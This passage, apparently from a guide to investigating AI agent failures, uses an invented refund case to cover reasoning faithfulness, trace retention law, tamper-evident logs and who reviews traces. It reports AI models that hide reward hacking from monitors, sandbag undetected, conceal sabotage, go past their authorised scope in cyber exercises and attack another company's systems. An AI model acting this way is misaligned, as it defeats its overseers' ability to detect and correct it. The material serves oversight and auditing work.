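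A deployer who sees only a summary learns of an influence only if the model's written reasoning mentions it and the summary keeps that mention. If the reasoning mentions a factor in 25% of cases and the summary keeps a hypothetical four out of five of those mentions, the deployer learns of it in 20% of cases.

### Tasks that require written reasoning

METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, thought readers were drawing too bleak a conclusion from such results. Its paper *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) points out that the planted hints were very easy to use. A model can copy an answer from a hint without mentioning it, so the text may omit the hint but still contain the steps the model needed to write down.

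The METR researchers repeated the experiment with more complicated clues, which the model had to work through to get the answer. When a clue was too hard to use without written reasoning, the text almost always showed the model using it. Monitoring the text for complicated plans can therefore reveal much more than one would expect from the 25% figure.

Chen and colleagues asked whether the text lists everything that swayed the model, while METR asked whether a model could do something difficult without leaving signs of it. An investigator may face either situation. An agent that breaks into another company's system has to plan, keep track of what it has tried and recover from failures, and much of this is likely to appear in writing. Infobae's *OpenAI admite que GPT-6 Astra reduce la capacidad humana para vigilar cómo* (2026) cites such a case, the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face,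 a platform for sharing AI models. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, led an inquiry into the attack and wrote that a lack of reasoning transcripts would have greatly hampered the inquiry.

Many ordinary business errors involve steps simple enough for a current model to do without writing out its reasoning. In the invented refund case, the model can check whether 24 is less than 30 without writing anything, so it may not have made its decision in the sentence about the return window.

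### Measurements from 2026

OpenAI's newer tests mostly measure monitorability, which is how well a reader, usually another model, can detect a given behaviour from the reasoning text. Monitorability is narrower than faithfulness, since a text may omit many influences on the model's behaviour and still be monitorable for fraud if it reliably reveals fraud.

On 3 September 2026, OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra was less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra had more control over its chain of thought and was less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers pushed it to evade OpenAI's monitors, it could deliberately underperform in an evaluation without being detected, and it could sometimes hide certain kinds of sabotage. OpenAI's fuller account in the system card, quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*,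 calls the decrease "substantial" and reports lower monitorability at most output lengths.

Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'* reports that OpenAI used more than 13,000 tasks to test whether models could alter their reasoning on instruction. For reasoning between 750 and 1,250 tokens long, GPT-5.5 Thinking managed this 1.7% of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1%, while Astra's success rate was 60.9%. A high score is a problem for an investigator because a model that can alter its reasoning on instruction can also alter it for whoever reads the log. In one evaluation, telling Astra that someone was monitoring its reasoning made it write less.

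Some of the results also count against METR's argument. In some successful simulated attacks at the highest reasoning settings, Astra wrote no reasoning and produced only tool calls. As models improve, they may be able to do harder tasks without writing out their reasoning. The tool calls remained, though, and they are a much better record of an attack than a written description of it.

OpenAI notes that the findings come largely from tests in which it instructed the model to evade monitoring. It saw no evidence that Astra was hiding reasoning inside ordinary-looking text, and concluded that evasion may mostly be a risk on tasks that need little reasoning, which fits METR's result. In a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as its predecessor. The evasion tests show what the model can do when told to evade monitoring,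 but they don't show that an agent handling returns will try to deceive its owner.

The cause of the decline is disputed. The Information reported, according to Infobae, that OpenAI developed Astra partly with a technique that makes the model more capable but conceals its reasoning. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called that report confused but gave no details. The decline has not reversed. OpenAI stated in its November 2026 system card, quoted by thezvi, that GPT-6.2 Astra is better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitoring of its reasoning in some tests. An investigator should therefore look up results for the exact model version in the trace. The 25% and 39% scores belong to models that a deployer is unlikely to be using now, and newer models may do better on some kinds of reasoning and worse on others.

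A model can write accurate and candid reasoning and still not act on it. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, put Astra through simulated cybersecurity exercises with a limited scope. Financial Express reports that Astra completed an attack on outside parties in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI found that, in its reasoning, Astra had often recognised the limits before going beyond them. This behaviour fell substantially once the instructions stated that anything not listed was out of scope. If an agent's reasoning includes "refunds above €200 need approval", a compliance officer can tell that the model was aware of the rule, but needs the records of tool calls and approvals to check whether the agent followed it.

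### Why penalising bad reasoning can hide the behaviour

Penalizing a model for writing that it intends to cheat may teach it to leave the intention out of its reasoning and still cheat. Reinforcement learning, the usual method for training reasoning models, makes whatever earned a reward more likely to recur. Suppose that cheating on a programming task earns a point, and that a monitor deducts a point whenever the reasoning mentions the cheating. The model can keep its point either by solving the task honestly or by cheating without mentioning it. When the honest solution is difficult, cheating without mentioning it may be easier to learn.

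In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI describe a model that learned tricks while being trained on programming tasks, such as making the tests pass without writing the required code. Its reasoning often explicitly described these tricks. A monitor with access to the reasoning caught 95% of a set of such cases, while one with access to only the actions and final outputs caught 60%.

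Baker and colleagues then made the monitor's judgement part of the reward. At first the model cheated less. With further training it went on cheating but stopped revealing its intention, and the monitor lost most of its value. The researchers recommended that developers avoid strong pressure of this kind on reasoning text, even if the model then openly writes unpleasant things.

Most deployers don't train their own models, but they can make a smaller version of the same mistake. If the retailer blocked every refund whose rationale contained "not sure", and a developer then rewrote the agent's instructions until the blocks stopped, the agent might have become more careful or might just have stopped using those words. To find out, the developer would have to check a sample of refunds against the policy. It is safer to treat worrying phrases as a reason to review a run than to try to make them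 appear less often.

### Asking the agent afterwards

After a failure, people often open a chat with the agent and ask why it did what it did. The model generates its answer from its current context, as it does any other text, even if the answer sounds like a recollection. The information available to it depends on how much of the original run is in that context.

The original reasoning is often missing. Anthropic explains that some older Claude models automatically discard reasoning from earlier turns, even if the scaffold sends it back. Newer ones keep it, but switching models can remove it. For example, if a run used Claude Fable 5.1 and the developer puts the question to Claude Opus 5.5, the earlier reasoning is removed. Similarly, OpenAI models older than GPT-5.6 don't receive reasoning from earlier turns by default, and from GPT-6.2 onwards, editing an earlier message can remove the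 reasoning that came after it.

In the invented case, the retailer may have moved to another model by the time accounting finds the error, and a developer may paste only the visible messages into a new conversation. The model's explanation is then an inference from messages the developer can also read, much like a Watson reconstruction but usually without the repeated attempts. The wording of the question can also distort the explanation. If someone asks why the agent ignored version 8 of the policy, the reply may be an apology for overlooking a document that the search never returned.

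Even with the reasoning in context, a model's explanation of how it reached an answer can still be wrong. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced the internal computations of Claude 3.5 Haiku. To add 36 and 59, the model estimated the sum along one path and worked out the last digit along another. When the researchers asked how it had got the answer, it described the method taught in schools, adding the ones and carrying the 1, which was not what it had done. This is one small example, but it is useful because the researchers could compare the explanation with the mechanism.

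In a later study, *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Lindsey inserted the internal pattern for a concept into a model and asked whether it noticed an unusual thought. Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best performers, correctly detected and named the concept about 20% of the time. Models may have some access to their own internal states, but that rate is too low to rely on this access to explain a €1,840 refund.

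Written reasoning can influence an action only if it comes before the action, because the model can then read it as it continues. An investigator can still ask the model for an explanation afterwards, since it may point to a document or tool result that everyone else has missed. The investigator should store that explanation as a separate item in the case file, with the question, the date, the model version and the context the model received, and never add it to the reasoning field of the original trace.

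### Reading step 4 of the invented refund case

Reasoning text is best used as testimony. A sincere witness can still be wrong or leave things out, so an investigator checks each part of a statement against independent evidence. For an agent, that evidence is mainly the context it received and the results of its tool calls.

Suppose the trace of the refund run contains this reasoning at step 4: "The laptop arrived 24 days ago. The policy allows 30 days for all goods. The return is in time." A reader can check each sentence separately.

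| Sentence | Evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| "The laptop arrived 24 days ago." | Order record from step 2 | Correct |
| "The policy allows 30 days for all goods." | Text returned in step 3 | Matches version 7, but version 8 was in force |
| "The return is in time." | Version 8, which allows 14 days for electronics | Wrong |

The second row matters most because it shows that the agent took the 30-day rule correctly from the search result. Without that result in the log, a reader couldn't tell from the agent's sentence whether it had found the rule or made it up.

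With only a summary, the investigator might have read "Checked the order and confirmed that the return is eligible." That sentence omits the number of days and the source of the rule, so the investigator could check almost nothing in it. They would have to start from the tool results in steps 2 and 3 and use the summary only to confirm that the agent had considered eligibility.

The reasoning also doesn't mention the price of the laptop, the customer's tone or any instruction to settle complaints quickly. That doesn't rule them out, because a model can respond to such things without mentioning them. The comparison of dates is still the best explanation so far, since it fits both the inputs and the action. But if the agent approved the refund again in a replay that supplied the 14-day rule, something other than the old policy must have contributed to its decision.

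## How long to keep traces and how to protect them

A good record is useful only if it still exists, unaltered, when someone needs it. In the invented refund case, accounting finds the error after nine days. But a customer may dispute a payment after two months, and a regulator may ask about it after two years. Many copies of the run's record will have expired by then, some within days.

### What model providers keep

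Model providers store some of the traffic between a deployer and a model, mainly to look for abuse or let a conversation continue later. The table shows the main terms that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google published in 2026. Anthropic's terms come from *API and data retention* and *How long do you store my organization's data?*, and Google's come from Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and zero data retention* and its page on abuse monitoring.

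| Service | What the provider keeps | Period |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, most API use | Abuse-monitoring logs, which may contain prompts and responses | Up to 30 days |
| OpenAI, Responses interface | Response data, unless the request switches storage off | At least 30 days |
| OpenAI, agents interface | The agent's saved state | Until deletion |
| Anthropic, API | Inputs and outputs | Up to 30 days |
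| Anthropic, Managed Agents | Session transcripts | Until the customer deletes them |
| Anthropic, flagged content | Inputs and outputs; safety scores | Up to 2 years; up to 7 years |
| Google Cloud, Deep Research agent | Prompts and session data | 7 days |
| Google Cloud, flagged prompts of customers on its online terms | Prompts | Up to 90 days |
| Google Cloud, "Advanced AI" such as Claude Fable and GPT Astra | All prompts and responses | Up to 30 days |

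Anthropic says on its help page that it deletes ordinary API data within 30 days, but its developer documentation states that it does not retain conversation content by default, except for the Fable and Mythos models, which require 30 days of retention. A deployer should plan for the shorter period.

Some deployers have a zero-retention agreement, under which the provider doesn't store prompts or responses after answering. These agreements need the provider's approval and have exceptions. Anthropic still keeps the results of its safety classifiers and may keep flagged content for up to two years. The agreement doesn't cover features that depend on storage, such as uploaded files and code execution, but Anthropic doesn't block requests that use them, so a deployer can leave copies with Anthropic without noticing. According to Google's *Zero data retention in the Gemini Developer API*, when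 an agent uses Google Search to support its answers, Google stores the agent's prompts and output for 30 days, and customers can't turn this off.

The terms also change quickly. In September, *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) reported that Anthropic was backing away from its 30-day requirement. But Anthropic's later documentation lists Fable 5.1 and 5.2 among the models that need 30 days' retention unless Anthropic expressly authorises otherwise. OpenAI began testing a system in August that sends it only a narrow safety signal, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). The content stays on the customer's infrastructure, or with OpenAI under encryption keys that the customer controls. A compliance officer should therefore save a dated copy of the terms for each model and service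 the agent uses.

### Why the deployer needs its own copy

On day nine of the invented case, a session that the provider deletes after 7 days would be gone, but a 30-day copy would have three weeks left. If accounting checked refunds only once a quarter, the 30-day copy might be gone too. Under a zero-retention agreement, the provider would never have kept a copy.

A surviving copy would still leave out much of what happened. It might include the policy text the model read, but it wouldn't show that version 8 was in force, which version of the scaffold was running or that the approver took 11 seconds. Providers also keep abuse logs for their own purposes. OpenAI, for example, uses its logs to enforce its usage policies, and a customer investigating a refund can't count on getting them.

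A zero-retention agreement limits only the provider. The deployer may still save every request and response on its own systems, subject to privacy law, and has more reason to do so because the provider will not keep copies. The saved responses can include encrypted copies of the model's reasoning, which the provider could not supply later. Google Cloud offers a setting that writes requests and responses to a table in the customer's own database, but it is off by default.

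### The AI Act's logging rules

The three articles on logs in the EU's AI Act cover only high-risk AI systems. These are mainly systems built into products that already need safety approval, and systems for uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, credit assessment and law enforcement. The invented refund agent probably isn't high-risk, but an agent that screens job applicants or assesses credit may well be.

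Under the Act, a "provider" is anyone who develops an AI system and places it on the market or uses it under their own name. A bank that builds a credit agent on a purchased model can therefore be both its provider and its deployer.

| Article | Who has the duty | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider, when designing the system | The system can record events automatically throughout its lifetime |
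| 19 | Provider | Keep the logs under its control for at least six months |
| 26(6) | Deployer | Keep the logs under its control for at least six months |

According to the European Commission's *Article 12* page, the recording is meant to identify situations in which the system may present a risk, help the provider monitor it after sale, and help the deployer monitor its operation. The article lists specific data only for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other biometric features. Those logs must include the times of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who verified the result. None of the three articles mentions reasoning text or the model's context, so a log could satisfy a narrow reading of them and still be of little use to an investigator.

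*Article 19*, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, and the European Commission's *Article 26* page both require a retention period of at least six months that suits the system's intended purpose, unless other EU or national law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise.

These duties don't apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act, moved the start to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for systems in regulated products. According to the National Law Review, the Annex III date had been 2 August 2026. Systems already on the market before the new dates fall under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. Companies often replace the models behind their agents, so a deployer should ask its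 lawyers whether that counts as a significant change.

The Omnibus also gives the EU's AI Office five years from an infringement to use its new enforcement powers against the companies it supervises directly. A company that deletes its logs after six months would lose its own record of what happened, including any evidence in its favour, four and a half years before that period ends.

### Longer periods in finance and healthcare

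Articles 19 and 26 require financial institutions subject to EU rules on internal governance to keep these logs as part of the documentation they already keep under financial services law. That law often sets longer retention periods. For example, the EU's MiFID II directive requires investment firms to keep records of calls and electronic messages about client orders for five years, or up to seven if the supervisor asks. These records could include an agent's messages to a client about an order.

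In US healthcare, the HIPAA Security Rule requires organizations to keep the documentation it mandates, such as security policies and records of required assessments, for six years. It also requires systems to record activity involving electronic health data but sets no separate retention period for those logs. A hospital therefore has to decide and document whether to keep its agents' traces for six years.

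### Standards for AI system logging

The AI Act doesn't give technical detail on how to build a log, and the standards intended to do so are unfinished. ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard for AI system logging, covers common capabilities, requirements and an information model for logging events, for use with a risk management system (StandICT.eu, *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging*). National standards bodies voted on the draft between November 2025 and February 2026. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reported that it had reached the final-draft stage by June, and StandICT.eu still listed it as a final draft in September.

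The European draft, prEN 18229-1, which was open for comment in June, is more closely tied to the Act. VDE's *A look into draft standards for AI system logging* explains that the draft covers how to use risk management to choose which events to log, which events a deployer needs for monitoring, and what the instructions for use should contain. The draft refers to ISO/IEC 24970 for help. If it becomes a harmonised standard, as the drafters intend, authorities would presume that a company following it meets the matching parts of the Act.

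Lawmakers cited delayed standards as one reason for postponing the high-risk rules. In January 2026, iTeh Standards' *prEN ISO/IEC 24970* gave 14 June 2027 as the publication date of the European version of the ISO standard. That is less than six months before the first logging duties begin, so a deployer that waits for the final texts may have little time to change its systems.

### What the GDPR limits

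The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, by contrast limits how long companies can keep personal data, though it sets no fixed periods. Under Article 5, a company may collect personal data only for specified purposes, may hold no more than those purposes require, and may keep it in a form that identifies people no longer than necessary. A company would have a weak case for keeping a customer's messages for ten years because they might be useful one day, but a much better one for keeping them for six months because customers can dispute a card payment for several months.

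The limit on purposes also protects employees. The retailer in the invented case needs to investigate wrong refunds, so it may record that the approver answered after 11 seconds. Using the same times later to rank staff would be a different purpose and would need its own justification. The same applies to a developer who wants to train a model on old traces.

Customers can ask a company to erase their data under Article 17. The company may refuse if it needs the data to meet a legal obligation or to bring or defend a legal claim, but it must show which part of the trace it needs for that purpose.

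### A schedule for the invented retailer

A deployer can meet most of these demands by splitting the trace into parts and keeping each part for a different length of time. The retention periods below are invented, as is the retailer.

| Part | Example from the refund run | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Content | The customer's messages, the order, the reasoning text | 6 months |
| Key table | Code K-5821 stands for this customer | 6 months |
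| Metadata | Times, tool names, model and scaffold versions, "returns policy, version 7" | 3 years |
| Payment record | €1,840 paid on order 48213 | As tax law requires |
| Company documents | Versions 7 and 8 of the returns policy | No limit, if they contain no personal data |

The key table lets the retailer replace names with codes in the rest of the trace. The same customer always gets the same code, so an investigator can see that one person asked for three refunds without learning who it was. The codes should be random, because if the retailer used a plain hash of the email address, anyone with a list of addresses could hash each one and look for a match.

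Under the GDPR, data with codes in place of names is still personal data as long as someone can match the codes to the names. The retailer therefore has to keep order numbers out of the metadata, because anyone with access to the order system could use them to find the customer. It should also assume that the messages may identify people, since customers write their names and addresses in them.

Someone who discovered the old policy after a year could still count the refunds that relied on version 7, because the version number is in the metadata. But the traces would no longer show which customers received those refunds or what the agent wrote about them. If the retailer might need to contact those customers after a year, it has to keep the key table longer and be able to explain why.

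Complaints, payment disputes and audit findings are a better guide to how long to keep traces than past investigations are, because they exist whether or not the trace does. If a deployer deletes trace content after 30 days, it will rarely be able to investigate failures that surface later, so it will look from its case files as if most failures surface within a month.

### Redaction on entry and on reading

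Redaction means removing or masking sensitive details. A deployer can redact a trace before saving it, or save the original and mask the details whenever someone views it. Redacting before saving protects better against a data breach because the sensitive details are never stored. But it can't be undone, and nobody knows in advance which details an investigation will need.

Suppose an automatic filter treats numbers as possible personal data. In the invented case, the saved reasoning at step 4 would read:

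```
The laptop arrived [NUMBER] days ago. The policy allows
[NUMBER] days for all goods. The return is in time.
```

An investigator could no longer check the comparison or see that the agent had relied on a 30-day rule. Masking names can also hide errors. If an agent confused two customers and paid the wrong one, and the filter replaced both names with "[NAME]", the trace would appear to involve only one customer.

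Redaction can also erase small differences in form. In the database queries that Ye and Dang sent, a hyphen in place of a comma disabled a filter on company size. Redaction software that mistook the size range for a telephone number would have removed the only sign of the error. Redaction makes an exact replay impossible as well, since a model that receives "[NUMBER]" has a different input from the original.

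Before storing a trace, deployers should redact only what investigators almost never need, such as passwords, access tokens and full card numbers. Replacing each name or address with its own consistent code preserves more evidence than replacing them all with the same blank. Masking the rest only when someone reads the trace keeps the stored evidence intact, but makes it more important to decide who may access the store. If the scaffold redacts anything before storage, it should record where, and which version of the filter it used, so that nobody later mistakes the placeholder for text the model received.

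### Legal hold

A legal hold is an instruction to stop deleting anything relevant to an incident or dispute. Someone marks the runs concerned, and the program that deletes old data skips them. The deployer should impose the hold as soon as it suspects a serious failure, even if nobody knows the cause yet, because it can lift a hold later but can't recover deleted data.

On day nine of the invented case, the hold should cover the trace, both versions of the policy, the search index that returned the old one, the scaffold code, the approval messages and the other runs that received version 7. The index is particularly easy to lose. A colleague might remove version 7 from it on day ten, which would prevent further wrong refunds but also destroy the evidence of why the search had returned it. The colleague should save a copy of the index first.

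The retailer should also ask the model provider that day to preserve whatever data it still has. The hold doesn't automatically apply outside the retailer's own systems, and a copy that the provider keeps for 30 days would expire three weeks later.

A hold needs an owner and a review date. The GDPR's limits still apply during a hold, so data kept for one dispute should return to its normal retention schedule when the dispute ends.

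### Protection against alteration

An agent should not be able to edit the record of its own actions. It might do so to hide something, or it might delete a log file while freeing disk space. The scaffold should write the record, or the deployer can route all model and tool calls through a separate program, called a gateway, that writes it. Either way, the record should go straight to storage where the agent's account cannot change or delete anything. This is especially important for coding agents, which often run commands on the same machine as their scaffold and could alter files there.

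People can alter records too. Append-only storage allows new records but blocks changes and deletions until a set date. For US broker-dealers, the Securities and Exchange Commission's Rule 17a-4 permits either this kind of storage or a system that keeps a time-stamped audit trail of every change and deletion. Some products still let an administrator override the lock, so a compliance officer should find out whether the deployer's product allows this and who can do it.

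The lock must not prevent scheduled deletion. If the retailer locked customers' messages for three years, it could not delete them after six months. One solution is to encrypt the content of each run with its own key and store the keys elsewhere. Deleting a key makes every copy of that run's content unreadable, including those in backups, but the retailer must make sure no copy of the key survives.

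### A hash chain over three records

A hash chain makes alterations visible. The software calculates each record's hash, a short code, from that record and the previous record's hash.

A toy version with small numbers shows how this works. To get each new code, multiply the previous code by 31, add the number in the new record, divide by 997 and keep the remainder. The chain starts from 1. Three records from the invented refund run give:

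```
policy version 7       1 × 31 + 7     =   38    remainder  38
refund of 1840        38 × 31 + 1840  = 3018    remainder  27
approval in 11 s      27 × 31 + 11    =  848    remainder 848
```

The employee who runs the policy store could hide that the search returned an old document by changing the 7 in the trace to an 8. The model would then appear to have ignored the correct policy.

| Record | Saved code | Code recalculated after the edit |
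|---|---|---|
| Policy version | 38 | 39 |
| Refund | 27 | 58 |
| Approval | 848 | 812 |

Anyone who recalculates the chain will find that the saved codes no longer match. If the employee also replaces 38 with 39, the mismatch moves to the refund record, because 39 produces 58, not the saved 27. To hide the edit, he has to recalculate every later code as well.

In the toy version, a forger could easily find another number that gives the same code. Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, which work on the whole text of a record and make it practically impossible to find a different text with the same hash.

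An employee who can rewrite the whole store can still recalculate the whole chain, so the deployer has to send the latest code regularly to somewhere the employee can't change it, such as an outside auditor or an account under another department's control. If the auditor has 848 and the store now gives 812 for the same record, someone has altered the history. The outside copy also makes it possible to detect whether anyone has removed records from the end, which the chain alone would not show. If the deployer sends one copy an hour, someone could still change the records added since the last copy.

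Ordinary deletion must not break the chain, so the software can keep customers' messages in the content store and put only a hash of each message in the chain. The retailer can then delete a message after six months, and the chain will still match. Someone could easily guess a short message such as "yes" and test the guess against the hash, so the software should add random characters to each message before hashing it and delete them with the message.

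### What a matching hash proves

A matching hash shows that a record has not changed since the software calculated the hash. The record may still have been wrong from the start, for example because a tool reported success after failing or a person entered a false approval. A record's timestamp is only as accurate as the clock of the machine that wrote it.

The chain can't show that the record is complete either. If the refund tool never produced a span, the next record follows the previous one and all the codes match. If the scaffold numbers each step at its start, a missing number reveals a step that began but left no record. To find steps that the scaffold never registered, the deployer has to compare the trace with records from other systems. In the invented case, the payment system should show exactly one refund for the order. The number of model calls on the provider's usage report should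 also match the number in the traces. If the provider counted 8 million calls in a month and the traces contain 7.6 million, one call in twenty is missing from the traces.

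## Who may read which part of a trace

A complete, unaltered trace contains much that most employees have no reason to read. The trace of the invented refund run, for example, includes a customer's name and messages, the retailer's instructions to its agent, and the number of seconds an employee took to approve a payment. Shi and DiFranzo's separate views would show each role only its part of the record, but the deployer would still have to decide what each view includes.

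A developer needs the full technical record but rarely needs to know who the customer is, so a code such as K-5821 can replace the name. The developer does need the name when it causes the fault, for example when an apostrophe in a surname breaks the order lookup.

A compliance officer checks the run against each rule that applied to it, so the officer's view should show accounts, permissions, approvals, rule versions and the result of checking the hash chain. The officer usually doesn't need the customer's messages. The officer also rarely needs the reasoning text, since a model that mentions a rule may still break it.

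A domain expert needs to see the case as a colleague would present it: what the customer wanted, the facts, the sources the agent used and what it decided. The view should also let the expert record a verdict and the reasons for it. Otherwise the expert's judgement may end up in a chat message that nobody can find when the same error returns.

| | Developer | Compliance officer | Domain expert |
|---|---|---|---|
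| Needs | Context, tool calls and results, errors, timings, model and scaffold versions | Accounts, permissions, approvals, rule versions, proof of integrity | The request, the facts, the agent's sources, the decision |
| Form | Searchable steps with the raw text | A list of rules, each marked kept, broken or undecidable, with links to the evidence | A short case file with a form for the verdict |
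| Hidden by default | Names, addresses, payment details, the approver's name | Customers' messages, reasoning text | Customers' names, raw logs, the agent's reasoning until the expert has given a verdict |
| Example: the invented refund | Step 3 returned policy version 7; the refund tool refused at step 5 and paid at step 8 | A named employee approved €1,840 after 11 seconds; the agent used version 7 while version 8 was in force | Laptop, delivered 24 days earlier, refunded under a 30-day rule. Verdict: "Wrong, electronics have 14 days" |

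The compliance officer would catch the outdated policy only if the scaffold had saved both version numbers. The returns manager could spot it without them, because anyone who handles returns every day knows that laptops must be returned within 14 days. The developer can see which version the search retrieved but has no particular reason to doubt it.

### Roles, masks and emergency access

An administrator gives each employee a role, and the trace store shows only the fields that the role permits. Roles should depend on an employee's work rather than seniority, since a head of engineering doesn't need customers' addresses any more than a junior developer does. The agent's own account should have no role, so that it can't read traces. METR argued in October 2026 that companies should treat observability tools, the software that collects and displays traces, as security-critical because AI systems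 are starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour.

All views should draw on the same record. If the retailer made one copy for developers and another for auditors, the copies could become different, and two people discussing step 3 might not be reading the same text. If a view masks customers' names, its search function has to use the masked text. Otherwise a developer could search for a customer's name, get one result, and learn whose run it is.

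Emergency access, which hospitals call "breaking the glass", lets someone see masked data for a limited time. In the invented refund case, a developer who suspected that the customer's wording had confused the agent could state this reason and open the messages of that one run for four hours. The software would notify the compliance officer and record everything the developer opened, in a log that developers can't edit. Someone has to read that log. If developers break the glass every week for the same field, the deployer is probably hiding too much from their normal view.

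The people who built an agent should not be the only ones who judge it. A developer who wrote the policy search might in good faith regard the old policy as somebody else's data problem. Someone outside the development team should therefore choose the runs for review and record the final verdict. Likewise, the approver in the invented case should be able to explain the 11 seconds but should not decide whether they were enough. A company with five employees can't give each of these jobs to a different person, but it can ask its outside accountant to choose the runs.

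### Whether current tools leave other readers out

Real Story Group, a consultancy that evaluates marketing software, claims that tracing tools serve developers and neglect compliance, finance and brand teams. Its *From Agentic Pilot to Production, Part 4* describes a client whose agent recommended a large investment in a channel that the brand had decided to play down. The logs listed the agent's tool calls but didn't show whether it had read the current channel policy or an outdated one, so the team spent two days reconstructing the decision by hand. The consultancy sells advice on this problem and does not name the client, so the case is only an illustration.

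Huang, Arokiaraj and colleagues (2026) make the related complaint in *Annotrace* that observability platforms record traces but offer no structured way to label them, while ordinary labelling tools don't represent steps or tool calls. They built a tool to fill this gap, so they have some incentive to describe it as wide. The lack of fields for users, permissions and approvals in OpenTelemetry's conventions is stronger evidence. However, UiPath recommends its traces for audits as well as debugging, and a deployer can build further views from structured data. The claim is broadly right about what products show, but the data can serve other readers if the deployer adds the missing fields.

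Research on reading traces has the same bias towards technical readers. *Insights Generator* (2026), a study of automated trace diagnosis, recruited only professional software engineers who could already read traces. *AgentStepper* (2026) tested a debugger for coding agents on six computer science students and six doctoral candidates. In *From Watching to Steering* (2026), 20 people with experience of coding agents answered questions about traces. They understood runs and located errors better and faster with a visual display than with a coding tool's native logs. A deployer can't learn from these results how well a claims handler would understand a trace.

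Technical readers don't find traces easy to understand either. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), 73.0% of the software practitioners surveyed believed they fully understood what their agents did, and 67.0% checked the reasoning, logs or trajectory. But almost half of those interviewed described their understanding as partial or absent. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) cites interviews with 17 developers who relied on spot checks and rules of thumb instead of full review. The researchers in *Atlas* (2026) drew their own matrices and dependency graphs because they could not answer their questions from a chronological log.

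### How well people find errors

The most detailed evidence comes from three small studies of an agent that operates a web browser, each with 12 employees of a large technology firm. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) first gave participants the ordinary trace, with a description of each action, summaries and screenshots. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes, and 10 of 12 attempts ended in a wrong answer. In six of them, the agent couldn't find the child's price and estimated it, and only three participants noticed. In another task, the log listed three items in a shopping cart that held two, and the participant believed the log.

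The second study compared three summaries of finished runs. Participants correctly assessed 39% of the wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a text linked to evidence, and 65% with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The tasks differed between the designs, so the ranking is tentative. The participants' explanations are more informative, because those who accepted a wrong answer often wrote that the agent's process looked reasonable.

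For the third study, the researchers built a new display based on the requirements and assumptions. Participants found errors faster with it but were not meaningfully more accurate, and when they missed an error they were more confident that the agent was right. *HANSEL* (2026), which tested linked evidence for checking web agents, found accuracy of 82.1%, compared with 75.0% for the ordinary display, but the difference was not statistically significant. Better displays seem to speed up checking more reliably than they improve its accuracy.

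The list of requirements and assumptions is still the best starting point for a domain expert's view. In the invented refund case, it would include the assumption that the 30-day rule covers laptops, and a returns manager would probably object at once. A flowchart of the same run would show a series of sensible-looking steps: reading the order, finding the policy, comparing the dates and asking for approval.

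### Reasoning text that persuades

Readers find it hard to tell which parts of a model's reasoning mattered. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) asked people which earlier step in a reasoning text had influenced a later one, and used counterfactual measurements on the model to establish the right answer. Participants were right 29% of the time, when guessing would have given 25%. Even on questions where they largely agreed, the majority was right only 42% of the time. Reviewers who confidently agree on how to read a trace may therefore all be misreading it.

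Reasoning can also persuade people to accept wrong answers. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) defines false trust as the chance that an answer is wrong when the reader has judged it correct. The rate was 41.9% for readers who saw a reasoning trace and 43.6% for those who saw a reasoning summary. It was lowest for readers who saw an explanation of both the merits and the demerits of the answer. According to *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), readers' trust depended mainly on whether they agreed with the model's answer, even when the reasoning was flawed.

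For this reason, domain experts in the table see the agent's reasoning only after they have given a verdict. The retailer could also withhold the agent's decision until the returns manager has decided whether to pay the refund.

The problem remains when a model reads the trace. In The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*, Hjalmar Wijk, METR's chief scientist, describes the AI analysis in METR's inquiry into OpenAI's agents as "very credulous". The agents' reasoning had often swayed it.

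### Agreement between people who label traces

To count failures by type, a deployer needs people to label traces, and their labels are useful only if different people would choose the same ones. Researchers usually measure this with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

```
kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)
```

Suppose two returns managers each judge the same 50 refunds and agree on 45 (90%). If each accepts nine refunds in ten, they would agree by chance on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%. Their kappa is then (0.90 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44, so their agreement is much weaker than the 90% suggests.

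Agreement between labellers is often poor at first. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026) reports a kappa of only 0.3 to 0.4 in its pilot, mainly because the labellers interpreted borderline cases and fine distinctions differently. After calibration, a person and a model agreed on the names of failures with a kappa of 0.72 for cases from research papers and 0.81 for cases from GitHub. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), three annotators who knew agent systems scored 0.72 on which agent was responsible and 0.64 on which step was decisive, using Krippendorff's alpha, a similar measure.

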